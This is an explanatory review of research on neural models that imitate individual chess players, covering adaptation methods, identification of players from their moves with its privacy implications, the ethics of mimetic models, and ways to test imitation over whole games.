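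To add a new player, Omi and colleagues freeze the network and the adapters and learn only the 256 numbers in the player's style vector, typically from 100 games. A vector trained on two players' games together closely resembled the average of their separate vectors. They also blended a weaker player's vector with a stronger player's, gradually increasing the stronger player's share, and had each blend play the stronger player's model. The blend's win rate rose roughly in a straight line until the two were about equal, so style vectors contain playing strength as well as style.

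A similar calculation changes one feature of a player's style. Omi and colleagues averaged the vectors of players who scored unusually high on a feature such as king danger, subtracted the average of all players, and added the difference to the vectors of 2,000 other players. The feature changed in the intended direction, and the other features changed modestly. Move-matching accuracy can't test the result because nobody plays in the altered style.

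### Grandmasters and Matilda

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tried Transfer Maia on grandmasters, but preliminary attempts did not produce the same gains. They suggest that the strongest players often choose nearly optimal moves, which ordinary engines already predict well. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate model for each of ten grandmasters. They add that such players all have broad repertoires and tend to converge on precise moves. Embeddings have brought only small improvements at this level. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026), they raised average accuracy for 16 champions from 45.0% to 45.5%. In *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026), they slightly improved the likelihood of eight elite players' moves.

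*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combines a fixed copy of Maia-3 with engine analysis to supply the calculation that population models lack, and adds a player embedding. Stockfish evaluates Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, which include the move actually played at least 99.7% of the time. A small network uses these evaluations to add a number δ to each move's score, which multiplies the move's odds by e^δ. In the invented position, a δ of −1 for the losing capture would lower its probability from 60% to 36% and raise castling to 48% and the retreat to 16%.

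Unlike the searches in Allie, this one doesn't choose the move. The small network learns from human games how much weight to give the engine's opinion, and before training it leaves Maia-3's predictions unchanged. A player embedding of 32 numbers can then shift the adjustments towards one person's preferences. The table shows how much each part reduced cross-entropy in held-out games:

| Players' rating | Matilda without player identity | Extra reduction from the player's embedding | Accuracy: Maia-3 to full Matilda |
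|---|---|---|---|
| 2500 to 2599 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 62.4% to 62.5% |
| 2800 to 2899 | 4.3% | 0.5% | 60.8% to 62.3% |
| 2900 to 2999 | 11.9% | 1.5% | 59.8% to 64.1% |
| 3000 and above | 21.9% | 1.1% | 61.1% to 68.4% |

The jump at 2800 is partly due to the experiment's design, because Matilda received no engine analysis for blitz positions below that rating. The table therefore can't show whether search would help predict players rated 2600. To isolate the effect of search above 2800, Carlson trained two versions of the network on a smaller set of games, differing only in whether they received the engine's evaluations. The evaluations reduced cross-entropy by 2.3% for players in the 2800s and 9.6% for those above 3000. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%, so extra training on strong players' games can't explain the gain.

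Search helped most when Maia-3's top prediction was a clear mistake and the player found the engine's first choice instead. It made predictions slightly worse when players avoided such a mistake but chose a different move from the engine's. In effect, the network gives more weight to the engine's move, and elite players find that move often enough for this to improve predictions overall.

Carlson also found that bots and accounts flagged for violating the site's rules had made 76 to 98% of the moves in the raw data for ratings above 3000. A model trained on those games would mostly imitate engines unless such accounts were removed first. After the clean-up, only 105 players rated 3000 and above remained in the test.

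Adding the player's identity improved predictions much less than adding search did, and most of the improvement from identity came in the first ten ply. The objection about memorised openings is therefore stronger for these elite players than for the amateurs in the Transfer Maia study. In Magnus Carlsen's games, the player embedding increased the reduction in cross-entropy from 6.2% to 9.6%, but this was measured on 373 positions. For another grandmaster, Matthias Bluebaum, the embedding made predictions slightly worse.

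Carlson then fitted embeddings for 3,922 club players and kept the rest of Matilda fixed. The average gain was 1.1%, rising from 0.3% for players rated 2250–2500 to 1.4% for those rated 1000–1250. He attributes the larger gain for weaker players to the wider range of moves they consider reasonable.

Another of his tests suggests that much of this gain doesn't come from modeling the individual. He gave new club players the average embedding of others near their rating, without using any of the new players' games, and cross-entropy fell by 0.8%. Matilda's generic embedding came from players rated 2500 and above, so a club player's embedding may mainly correct for the difference in strength. Maia4All's matched embeddings likewise line up largely by strength, so its improvement may come partly from estimating a player's level more precisely than a rating group does.

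### Choosing a method by number of games

Which method makes sense depends largely on how many of the player's games are on record. The limits in this table are approximate because the studies used different players and base models.

| Games available | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | A population model with the player's rating | There is nothing to adapt to |
| 1 to 20 | Start from similar players and tune only the embedding | With 20 games, Maia4All gained 1.8 points over Maia-2 |
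| 20 to 500 | The same, or a style vector from about 100 games | With 500 games, Maia4All gained 2.2 points over Maia-2 |
| 500 to 2,500 | Tune the embedding and the shared network | Tuning both added about 0.3 points with 500 games |
| More than 2,500 | Fine-tune a separate copy of the network, or use style vectors for many players | Transfer Maia gained 2 to 5 points over the nearest Maia |

With very few games, the starting embedding makes the biggest difference. When Carlson started new players from a neutral embedding, tuning on 10 moves made predictions worse, tuning on about 60 moves (two games) left them about as accurate as before, and tuning on 500 reduced cross-entropy by 0.9%. Starting from the average embedding for the player's level avoided the early drop in accuracy, but it also mixed strength into the embeddings, which could then predict 48% of the variation in players' ratings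 instead of 12%. That matters for studying style separately from strength, but not if the only goal is accurate prediction.

For players rated above about 2800, engine analysis brings a much larger gain than a player embedding, so it should come first. Below that level, the published tests don't settle whether engine analysis is worth the extra computing.

An average gain also doesn't guarantee an improvement for a particular player. In Carlson's main test, a player's own embedding beat the generic one for 61.5% of players. The safest approach is to hold out the player's most recent games and use the individual model only if it predicts the moves in them better than the population model.

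This check needs more games than the adaptation itself. If exactly one of the two models predicts the move correctly in 15% of positions, detecting a two-point difference in accuracy at the usual 95% level would take about 1,500 held-out positions, or nearly 40 games. Someone with only 20 games can't confirm that the model has learned their habits, and has to rely on how well adaptation works on average for other players.

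## Identifying a player from the moves

A model of one player should predict that player's moves better than other players' moves, so it can help identify who played a set of games. Researchers call this behavioral stylometry, after the older practice of identifying authors by their writing style. One method runs many players' models on the unknown games and picks the player whose model predicts the moves best. Another turns the games into an embedding and finds the known player with the most similar one. Given 100 games, both methods can identify one person among hundreds, and the embedding method also works among thousands. However, both rely heavily on the player's choice of openings.

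### Comparing individual models

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried the first approach with the 400 models they had made by fine-tuning Maia, each to a single player. They ran all 400 models on one player's games, counted how many of that player's moves each model predicted correctly, and guessed the player whose model had the highest count. Random guessing would be right 0.25% of the time.

| Games available | All moves | Only moves after ply 10 | Only moves after ply 30 |
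|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

Accuracy falls sharply without the early moves, and the smaller number of moves can't explain this. The method identified 86% of players from ten whole games, which contain about 400 moves by each player if a player makes about 40 per game. It identified only 55% from the moves after ply 30 in a hundred games, even though there are about 2,500 of these. A late move is therefore much less useful than an early one for identifying a player with this method.

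A simple classifier, trained for comparison on only the number of centipawns each move lost, identified the correct player at most 1.4% of the time. The size of a player's errors is therefore much less useful for identifying them than their choice of moves.

They also repeated the test on whole games using only the blunders. Accuracy rose slightly, from 98.3% to 98.9%, and they concluded that mistakes are the most revealing moves. The rise amounts to only two or three of the 400 players, but comparing similar numbers of moves supports their conclusion. By their count, about 35% of moves were blunders, or about 1,400 in 100 games. Thirty whole games contain about 1,200 moves of all kinds, and using those identified only 94% of players. The 35% looks high, since Dziwniel and Lu counted 11.6% even in severe time trouble, but if there were fewer blunders, the result would be even more impressive.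 The test included the opening, so some of these blunders may be dubious opening moves that a player repeats out of habit.

### Why a small gain is enough

An individual model is typically only 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate on its own player than on others, but over many moves that can be enough to identify the player. If the player's own model predicts 55% of moves correctly and another model predicts 50%, the expected lead after 4,000 moves is 200 correct predictions, far more than chance usually produces.

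McIlroy-Young and colleagues calculated how many moves are enough to identify a player. They assumed that predictions are independent, that every other player's model predicts a move correctly with probability p, which is at least 0.5, and that the player's own model does so with probability p(1 + ε). After m moves, the expected number of correct predictions is pm for each of the other models and pm(1 + ε) for the player's own.

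Now set a threshold halfway between them, at pm(1 + ε/2). The method names the right player if that player's model exceeds the threshold and all the others fall short. A Chernoff bound, which limits the chance that a sum of independent events ends up far from its mean, puts the chance that any one of the n models lands on the wrong side below e^(−ε²m/24). The chance that at least one of them does is therefore below n·e^(−ε²m/24). To keep this below a chosen failure rate δ, it is enough that:

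m > (24/ε²) [ln n + ln(1/δ)]

With 400 players, an advantage of ε = 0.1 (50% against 55%) and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is 2,400 × (5.99 + 2.30), or about 19,900 moves, which is about 500 games. The published calculation has ln(100) instead of ln(1/0.1), or ln(10), which would give about 25,400 moves, although the paper says fewer than 20,000 are enough. The proof also reverses an inequality in the step for the player's own model, but correcting it doesn't change the bound as long as ε is at most 0.5.

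Identification can work in large groups because, under this formula, the number of moves needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of players. Going from 400 candidates to 40,000 raises it from about 19,900 moves to about 31,000. The advantage ε matters much more, because halving it quadruples the number of moves.

In practice, far fewer games are enough, because the bound is a guarantee and overstates how often chance produces large deviations. Under the same assumptions, the usual normal approximation lowers the requirement to about 2,400 moves, or 60 games. Real models need even fewer if they tend to predict the same obvious moves correctly, since luck then affects their counts in the same way. However, the approximation predicts that fewer than 1% of identifications from 100 games after ply 10 would fail, and about 5% did. This is probably because the advantage varies, and some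 players' own models predict their moves barely better than other people's models do.

Identification is a weak test of imitation because small differences in accuracy add up over many moves. A model can get 45% of a player's moves wrong and still identify that player almost every time, provided that the other models get 50% wrong.

### Comparing embeddings

Comparing individual models takes a lot of data and computation, because each one needs thousands of games for training and every model then has to process the unknown games. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues avoided this by using a single network. They adapted the method, which they first presented in 2021, from systems that recognise people by their voices.

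The network receives each of the player's moves as a pair of positions, one before the move and one after it. Convolutional layers turn each pair into a list of numbers, and a transformer combines the lists from one game into an embedding of 512 numbers. The average of a player's game embeddings represents the player. To identify someone, the researchers average the embeddings of the unknown games and look for the known player whose average has the highest cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

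Training teaches the network to place games by the same player close together and games by different players far apart. Each step uses 20 games from each of 40 players. For a game with embedding y, the program calculates a score for every player k in the batch:

S_k = w · cos(y, c_k) + b

Here c_k is the average embedding of player k's games, and w and b are numbers that the network learns. For the player who really played the game, the average leaves that game out, since otherwise the game would partly be matched with itself. The loss for a game by player j is:

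L = −S_j + ln Σ_k exp(S_k)

The loss is the cross-entropy of a guess about who played the game. Suppose a batch has only three players, and a game scores 4 for the right player and 2 and 1 for the others. Converting the scores to probabilities gives the right player 84%, and the loss is −ln 0.84, or 0.17. If the right player scored only 2, the probability would be 42% and the loss 0.86. To lower the loss, the network has to move the game towards its player's average and away from the other players' averages.

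The main network trained on 63.7 million blitz games by 16,181 amateurs. In the tests, it received 100 games by each candidate and 100 other games by the player it had to identify. The researchers compared it with a simple baseline that records only the player's first five moves in the available part of each game and averages these records over the games.

| Players to identify | Candidates | Part of the game | Five-move baseline | Embedding |
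|---|---|---|---|---|
| 578 amateurs new to the network | 2,844 | From move 15 | 24% | 86% |
| The same | 2,844 | All | 93% | 98% |
| Amateurs with at least 5,000 games | 9,465 | From move 15 | 17% | 74% |
| Amateurs with at least 1,000 games | 41,184 | From move 15 | 8% | 54% |
| The 400 players with individual models | 400 | From move 15 | 48% | 95.3% |
| The same | 400 | All | 99.0% | 99.5% |

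The network identified new players about as accurately as those whose games it had trained on (86.0% and 85.3%), so adding someone requires no further training. Accuracy levelled off at around 50 games each for the candidate and the unknown player. It fell to 54% in the largest test, where the pool was 14 times larger and included less active players, whose habits Frisoni and colleagues consider less settled. Either change could have lowered accuracy, and the test can't separate their effects.

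For the 400 players with individual models, comparing those models identified 55.2% of the players from move 15 on, while the embedding identified 95.3%. The embedding network can't choose moves, so it can't imitate the players it recognises.

### How much comes from the opening

On whole games, the five-move baseline, which records only a player's first five moves, identified 99.0% of the 400 players. Comparing 400 individual neural networks identified slightly fewer, 98%. That result is therefore not evidence that the individual models learned anything beyond openings. Results from later moves are better evidence, which is why McIlroy-Young and colleagues built their main test around games from move 15 on.

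Leaving out the early moves doesn't remove the opening's influence, because the arrangement of the pawns at move 15 often reveals how the game began. When the researchers plotted embeddings of top players based only on later moves, players with the same favourite first move still clustered together.

They also trained a network only on moves from move 15 on. It identified 39% of 232 players, while the main network identified 99.3% of them from the same late moves. They think the main network uses what it learned about openings even when the opening moves are left out. Training on shorter stretches of each game may also have hurt the other network. Its 39% is still about 90 times better than chance, so later moves do help identify a player, but part of that accuracy may again come from familiar positions that arise from a favourite opening.

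McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tested whether a player's embedding changes with the opening. They took individual players' games as White and calculated separate average embeddings for the two most common first moves, e4 (advancing the king's pawn two squares) and d4 (advancing the queen's pawn two squares). A player's two averages were as far apart as those of different players, with a cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) of 0.27.

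The embedding therefore represents a player together with the positions that player usually reaches, so it is misleading to call it a measure of personal style that holds in any position. This combination may be just what is needed to predict an opponent's next game, but a teacher who wants to know how a pupil thinks would need to separate the pupil's style from the positions.

### Players with similar ratings

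The network might also recognise strength instead of the individual, since it could narrow down 2,844 candidates by estimating the player's rating. To check this, the researchers restricted the candidates to players in the same 100-point rating band. From move 15 on, the network identified 92.5% of 522 players in the 1900s and 96.8% of 340 players in the 1700s.

These figures are higher than the 86% for the full pool because there are fewer candidates, not because similar players are easier to tell apart. A fairer comparison is with the 400 players who have individual models, whose ratings vary widely. The network identified 95.3% of them, so having candidates of nearly equal strength seems to make little difference. A network that recognised only ratings would do hardly better than chance within a band. The control therefore rules out rating as the main explanation for the network's accuracy,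 but the experiments on openings don't rule out openings.

### Fewer games and more players

The network that Maia4All uses to match new players with similar ones can also identify players from their moves. Tang and colleagues report that, given 800 positions (about 20 games), it identified the right player among 1,100 candidates 89% of the time. They left out the first ten ply (five moves by each side) of each game.

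This task is easier than the small number of games suggests. The 1,100 candidates are the prototype players the network trained on, so it never had to recognise anyone new. They also come from all levels, so the network can exclude most of them by strength. Tang and colleagues found that matching became harder as they added more prototypes to each group.

The shared model with style vectors can identify players from a much larger group. Omi and colleagues fit a new style vector to the unknown games and look for the most similar one on record. Using 100 games each, this method identified 94.4% of 10,000 players from among 47,864 candidates. For 10,000 players not in the model's training data, accuracy was 87.6%. For the 400 players from the earlier studies, it was 99.8% with 100 games and 98.8% with 30.

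Unlike the embedding network, this model can also play in the style of the people it recognises. But Omi and colleagues compared it with the older methods' results on whole games, where the five-move baseline alone reaches 99% among 400 players. Style vectors also encode playing strength. The high scores therefore don't show how much the vectors capture beyond a player's openings and level.

### Top players

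Top players are much harder to recognise from their later moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues collected games by players on the Lichess and Chess.com leaderboards and tested whether the main network could pick out 408 of these players from 2,157 candidates. Given the moves from move 15 on, it identified the right player 31% of the time, compared with 4% for the baseline. Adding the 2,844 amateurs to the candidates barely changed the result, so the network rarely confused top players with amateurs.

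The network may have done poorly partly because it had trained only on amateurs' blitz games, while the top players' games came from all time controls. But a network trained on 1,813 top players did even worse, at 11%, no better than one trained on just 400 amateurs. Small training sets hurt both networks, but the comparison still suggests that strong players are harder to tell apart. Frisoni and colleagues attribute this partly to the opening theory that strong players share.

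With whole games, the baseline, a simple record of five opening moves, identified 65% of the top players, while the main network identified only 55%. Top players' openings are therefore still distinctive, and the network used them less effectively than the baseline did.

Frisoni and colleagues studied a much smaller group, the ten grandmasters for whom they had fine-tuned separate models. In nine of ten cases, the model that gave the highest probability to a grandmaster's games was the one fine-tuned for that grandmaster. They also trained a network to identify players from images of the board. The right grandmaster was among its top three guesses 68% of the time and its top five 80% of the time, compared with 30% and 50% for random guessing.

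Each model's advantage on its own grandmaster was largest in the opening but continued into the endgame. Frisoni and colleagues take this as proof that the models learned more than memorised openings. The result rules out simple recall of the first moves, but familiar middlegames could still have influenced it.

### Anonymous accounts

Many active players have several accounts, sometimes on different sites. A strong player may use an anonymous one to try out new ideas before a tournament or to avoid attention. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that embeddings could link such an account to its owner, and that people would probably be surprised by how few games this takes. Alexandra Wood said in the journal *Science* that studies like theirs "shed light on a significant mode of privacy loss", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI unmasks anonymous chess players, posing privacy risks*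 (2022).

The published accuracies don't directly measure this risk. The researchers split each account's games at random, so the known and unknown games came from the same period and mostly had the same openings. Someone may play differently on a second account. The right player was also always among the candidates in these tests. In practice, the account's owner may not be on the list, and a method that always picks the nearest match will then pick the wrong player.

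Reporting no match when the best one is poor would help, and the individual models make this possible because they all badly predict the moves of a player who isn't among the candidates. But the cut-off would have to be very strict. Even if a method wrongly matched such a player with only one in 10,000 candidates, comparing the player's account with 41,184 candidates would produce about four false matches.

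Because identification depends on openings, players can also get some protection by changing them. Two accounts are harder to link if the player uses e4 on one and d4 on the other, although the player then has to give up familiar openings. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that this effort falls on the people who want privacy, and that marginalised people often benefit most from anonymity.

The chess team defends its research by arguing that chess is a relatively harmless place to find out how revealing behaviour can be. Its method could be applied to other records of decisions, and Omi and colleagues have already identified 86.7% of players of the video game Rocket League among 2,000 candidates. Because of the ethical concerns, the chess team restricted access to its code and trained network, which makes misuse harder but also stopped Frisoni and colleagues from testing the network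 on their grandmasters.

### Practising against, replacing or copying a person

A model that can both predict a player's moves and play like them raises issues even when nobody is anonymous. In *Mimetic Models*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) define a mimetic model as one that learns from one person's data and simulates what that person would do in new situations. They distinguish between the person the model imitates, its builder, its operator and anyone who interacts with it. Many of the ethical problems arise because these people have different interests.

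In chess, the most immediate use is preparing for an opponent. Players have always studied their rivals' published games, but they had to work out for themselves how a rival would handle a new position. With a model of the rival, they could play hundreds of practice games, take back moves to try alternatives, or have a superhuman engine search for the rival's weaknesses. The contest may be unfair if only one player has such a model. The rival also never agreed to this use of their games, even though the games are public.

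Nobody has shown that practising against a model works better than ordinary preparation. For now it may also be least useful against grandmasters, the players others would most like to beat, because individual models have brought much smaller gains for them than for amateurs. A club player can easily find the 20 games that Maia4All needs to model another club player.

A model could also take a person's place. The paper's examples include an online tutoring company that replaces a popular tutor with a model of that tutor, and a tournament organiser who uses a model of Magnus Carlsen when he is unavailable. Unlike ordinary automation, which replaces people whose work is interchangeable, such a model is valuable because it copies what is unusual about one person, who may lose income to it. Top players have charged up to tens of thousands of dollars for a single game.

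Copying someone can also harm their reputation. Bobby Fischer forfeited his world championship match against Anatoly Karpov in 1975, and fans might have models of the two players play that match. If the Karpov model won, people might think less of Fischer because of a match he never played. Researchers have argued that this danger can grow as models improve, because viewers will blame a crude model for its mistakes but will blame the person for the mistakes of an accurate one.

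Viewers could easily overestimate that accuracy. The paper cites successful identification as a sign that individual chess models are already realistic enough for some of these uses. But a player can be identified even if their own model predicts their moves only slightly better than other people's models do. Even in the best group of the Transfer Maia study, the models chose a different move from the player more than 40% of the time.

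These models may also have benefits, especially when people run models of themselves. A chess coach could let many students play a model of the coach at the same time, without the fatigue of playing them all in person. The coach might charge less for these games and more for a personal lesson, while reaching far more students. Consent is much less of a problem in this case, but the students should know whether they are facing the coach or the model.

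## Testing a single-player model over whole games

An individual model predicts its player's moves somewhat better than a population model, and researchers can use it to identify the player. Neither result shows that the model would play whole games on its own the way that person does. Omi and colleagues had models of ordinary players play whole games against each other, but reported only win rates. So far, researchers have compared games played by individual models with the players' real games only for top players.

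### One habit can identify a player

Suppose a player has dozens of habits that are unusual for the rating band, and a model learns only one, pushing a rook's pawn soon after castling. The model then correctly predicts about one more move per game than a population model, or about 100 more over 100 games. The two models make the same predictions for all other moves, so luck hardly affects the comparison, and this one habit is enough to identify the player. But when the model plays a 40-move game, 39 of its moves are those of an average player in the band.

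Real models can come close to this extreme. Hanna learned a separate vector for each of eight elite players and tested the vectors on about 5,900 held-out positions per player. Each player's own vector fitted that player's moves best, but it raised the probability of those moves by an average of only 0.7% compared with no vector, and 0.4% compared with the other players' vectors. An advantage of 0.4% per move, multiplied over 5,900 moves, gives odds of more than 100 billion to one in favour of the right player, even though the model's choices have hardly changed.

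### Positions of the model's own making

An accuracy test takes every position from the person's own games, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect the positions that follow. When the model plays a whole game, its moves help determine the later positions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how errors can then compound. An untypical move leads to a position less like those the model was trained on, where it is less accurate, and its next move may lead to a position even less like them.

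Suppose a model departs from its player's behaviour on 1% of moves in familiar positions. If it always recovers at once, it makes 0.4 such moves in a 40-move game. If it never behaves like the player again after the first departure, the expected number over T moves with an error rate of ε is:

Σ (1 − (1 − ε)^t) for t = 1 to T, or roughly εT²/2 when εT is small

With ε = 0.01 and T = 40, the exact sum is 7.2. The worst-case error therefore grows with the square of the game's length. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the same worst-case growth but notes that plain imitation often works well in practice. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robotics, recommends checking imitators on complete tasks for this reason.

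Chess is probably far from the worst case, because population models train on hundreds of millions of positions and already have to cope with new ones in almost every game. What a single-player model has learned about its player's habits is more at risk. For instance, someone who always trades queens early leaves few examples of how they play with the queens on the board. If the model misses the trade once, it has to play the rest of that game mostly from generic habits.

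Playing whole games also reveals faults that don't show up in a model's accuracy at predicting moves. The ten grandmaster models of Frisoni and colleagues predicted 45 to 50% of their players' moves, but scored only 58 to 66% against the weakest level of Stockfish. They lost 13 to 22% of the games by attempting an illegal move.

Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, fine-tuned a separate version of a model for each of 14 top players and had each version play 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish. Accuracy in predicting the player's moves rose for 13 of the 14, by up to 3.2 percentage points. The version for Hikaru Nakamura moved closest to its player, with accuracy rising from 54.1% to 57.2%, but it also lost the most strength, with its rating falling from 1890 to 1850. These ratings are on Stockfish's own scale, but Nakamura is rated above 2800, and the difference in scales is unlikely to explain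 such a large gap. Badanin concludes that fitting a player's style more closely makes a model weaker. However, a faithful imitation of a much stronger player should have made the model stronger.

The games a model generates can still be recognisable as its player's. When Frisoni and colleagues applied their image-based identification network to games their models had played, its top five guesses included the right grandmaster 72% of the time, compared with 80% for real games and 50% for random guessing. They took this as a sign that the models keep their players' habits in actual play, but considered the network too unreliable for their main analysis. A few recognisable habits could also produce this result.

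### Comparing distributions

People vary their moves, so a better test compares how often the model and the person do each thing. One measure for this is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For a player's frequencies P and a model's frequencies Q, it is:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P ∥ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ∥ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with base-2 logarithms. The JSD is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. Unlike D_KL, it stays the same when P and Q are swapped.

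Suppose a player opens with the king's pawn in 75% of games and the queen's pawn in 25%, while a model always chooses the king's pawn. Then P = (0.75, 0.25), Q = (1, 0) and M = (0.875, 0.125), which gives:

- D_KL(P ∥ M) = 0.75 log₂(0.75/0.875) + 0.25 log₂(0.25/0.125) = 0.083
- D_KL(Q ∥ M) = log₂(1/0.875) = 0.193
- JSD = ½ (0.083 + 0.193) = 0.138

This model matches the player's first move in 75% of games. A model that draws its first move at random with the player's own frequencies matches it in only 62.5% (0.75² + 0.25²), but its JSD is 0. The first model has higher accuracy, although the second reproduces the player's real repertoire.

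The JSD also has a limitation, because it compares how often the player and the model make each choice but not when they make it. If the player opens with the queen's pawn only against certain opponents, and those games are a quarter of the total, a model that opens with it in a random quarter of games still scores 0, a perfect match.

### Sixteen champions

Sogliuzzo and colleagues used the JSD to test models of 16 leading players of the past, including Capablanca, Fischer and Karpov. They gave each player a new embedding in Maia-2, copied from the one for ratings of 2000 and above, and trained only that embedding. A third version added a tree search with 100 simulations per move that left out moves to which the model gave a probability below 1%.

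They described each move using 2,304 numbers for the board before and after it, rather than familiar habits such as castling or trading queens. A neural network compressed these to 128 numbers, and another method, UMAP, reduced those to a point on a flat map that keeps similar moves close together. They divided the map into a 15 by 15 grid and counted the moves in each cell. They then used the JSD to compare the model's counts with those from the player's training games.

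| Moves compared with the player's training games | Average JSD | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own moves in the test games | 0.046 | |
| Maia-2 for players rated 2000 and above | 0.159 | 45.0% |
| Maia-2 with the player's embedding | 0.141 | 45.5% |
| The same with tree search | 0.101 | 26.3% |

The first row shows how much each player's own games vary. This JSD was at most 0.069, while the JSD between two different players was at least 0.101. The measure therefore separates these players, though partly by era. Several players from the same era had relatively low JSDs from each other, which may reflect the openings and theory of their time.

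The embeddings brought the models slightly closer to their players on average, but the effect varied by player. Anand's embedding lowered the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) from 0.148 to 0.094, while Fischer's raised accuracy by 0.8 points and left the JSD almost unchanged (0.174 and 0.176).

The result for search is harder to interpret. With search, the models chose the player's move in only about a quarter of positions, yet search lowered the JSD by more than the embeddings did. Sogliuzzo and colleagues suggest that search leads to moves typical of the player even when they differ from the move played. They also acknowledge that search may simply spread the moves more evenly over the map. This is a serious possibility because the JSD doesn't measure whether a move suits the position.

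The study does not report two comparisons that would help show whether the improvement comes from modeling the individual player. The first would test Maia-2 with the same search but no player embedding. If its JSD fell just as much, the improvement would have nothing to do with the individual. The second would compare each player's model with the other players' games, to check that the Fischer model resembles Fischer more than Tal.

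This test also doesn't cover whole games. The models chose one move in each position from the player's own test games, so they always started from a position the player had really reached, and their errors couldn't compound from move to move.

### Amadeus: models that play each other

In an experiment called Amadeus, Hanna tested over whole games whether separately learned models of two players can reproduce what happens when those players meet. The eight players were Carlsen, Nakamura, Nepomniachtchi, So, Caruana, Vachier-Lagrave, Aronian and Firouzja, who form 28 pairs. Hanna withheld all 1,609 recorded games between them, 25 to 131 per pair, and modelled each player only from games against others. The base model was trained from scratch because the public Maia-3 might have been trained on these players' games.

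Hanna personalised the base model in two ways. The first replaces the embedding for the player's rating with a learned vector of 128 numbers. The second reranks the base model's five most likely moves using a learned style vector. After seeing the results, Hanna also tried combining the two.

For each pair, the models played 10,000 games with both sides personalised, 10,000 with neither, and 10,000 with each side personalised alone. The unpersonalised model is a strong baseline because it had trained on elite games without the eight players and received each player's typical rating.

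All versions drew their moves from five candidates, after a quick Stockfish check reduced the probability of weak ones. A move that lost 50 centipawns kept about 37% of its original weight relative to the best candidate. This prevented absurd blunders but also made the players' models less distinct from each other.

Hanna compared the synthetic games with the real ones using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of frequencies. For the player who opens with the king's pawn in 75% of games and the model that always does, the distance is ½ (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.25, so a quarter of the model's games would have to change to match the player's frequencies. Hanna calculated this distance for the results (a win for either player or a draw) and for opening families, such as the Sicilian Defence.

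| Method | Results: neither side personalised, then both | Openings: neither side personalised, then both |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vector | 0.164, 0.150 | 0.554, 0.537 |
| Reranked moves | 0.163, 0.163 | 0.555, 0.437 |
| Combination | 0.163, 0.152 | 0.554, 0.444 |

The learned vectors brought the results closer to the real ones in 22 of the 28 pairs, but changed the openings only a little. Reranking improved the openings in 27 pairs but did not change the results overall. The learned vector takes the place of the rating, so it may have improved the results by matching each player's strength rather than style.

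To check whether each model had to be paired with its own player, Hanna tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight models to the eight players. With reranking, the correct assignment gave the best match to the real openings. The average assignment scored 0.580, worse than the 0.555 without any personalisation, so the improvement depended on pairing the models with the right players. For results, the correct assignment ranked only 8,096th with reranking and 143rd with the learned vectors.

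The distances look large partly because there were so few real games. Even if a model's opening frequencies were exactly right, a small sample of real games would differ from them by chance. Hanna estimated this sampling error by drawing equally small samples from the synthetic games. For openings, it was 0.381 without personalisation and 0.319 with reranking, probably because the personalised models concentrate on fewer openings. About half of the apparent improvement of 0.118 may therefore come from the smaller sampling error. The distances still exceeded the sampling error in every version, so the models did not fully reproduce either the openings or the results.

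Part of the remaining gap may arise because the models could neither resign nor agree to a draw, as top players do. Another part may be specific to the two players, such as an opening that one saves for the other. Hanna can't separate such effects from ordinary faults in the individual models.

Comparing opening families is also a weak test of middlegame play. A simple table of each player's opening choices against outsiders would be a useful extra baseline. If it predicted the withheld openings just as well, the models' agreement with those openings would be evidence only that they had learned repertoires, not how the players think.

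### A test plan

A fuller test would exclude from training all the player's games after a certain date, against some opponents, or in one or two openings the player uses occasionally. The model would then play whole games with the same colours and time control as the real ones, against human-like opponents of the same strength.

The comparison should cover more than results and openings. Badanin counts how often queens are off the board by ply 40, what share of moves are pawn moves, and which side the model castles on. The share of games with queenside castling rose from 13% to 94% when a model that follows written requests was asked to castle queenside and attack. The published tests of the 14 player models cover only accuracy and strength. The same counts would show whether the Nakamura model trades queens as often as Nakamura does.

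Any distance between model and player needs two reference points. One is the distance for a population model at the same rating, D_population. The other is the distance between two separate samples of the player's own games, D_self, with samples of the same size as those used for the models. The share of the gap that an individual model closes is:

(D_population − D_individual) / (D_population − D_self)

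In the study of 16 champions, the embeddings closed 16% of the gap, or (0.159 − 0.141) / (0.159 − 0.046). Adding search raised this to 51%, subject to the reservations about smoothing. The population model was a general one for ratings of 2000 and above, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in playing strength.

In a related check, Omi and colleagues learned up to 50 style vectors for each of 50 players, each from a separate sample of the player's games. Each player's vectors were far more similar to each other than to other players' vectors. This shows that the vectors are stable, but not that the model's moves vary in the way the player's do.

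A player's strength and style also drift over time, which is partly why Tang and colleagues limited the games of their prototype players to a single year. Omi and colleagues point out that most research on chess players assumes they stay the same over time and against different opponents. A tester can allow for drift by measuring the distance between the player's own earlier and later games. If a model matches the earlier games well and the later ones badly, and the player's own games have shifted by a similar amount, the model is out of date and needs newer games.

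The table shows which of these tests the studies have carried out.

| Test | On positions from real games | In whole games |
|---|---|---|
| Later months | McIlroy-Young and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, Carlson | None |
| New opponents | Not tested separately | Hanna |
| Unfamiliar openings | Only new positions, by McIlroy-Young and colleagues | None |
| Population model at the same rating | McIlroy-Young and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, Carlson | Hanna |
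| The player's own variation | Sogliuzzo and colleagues | None; Hanna estimated sampling error only |
| Change in the player over time | Only accuracy one month ahead, by McIlroy-Young and colleagues | None |

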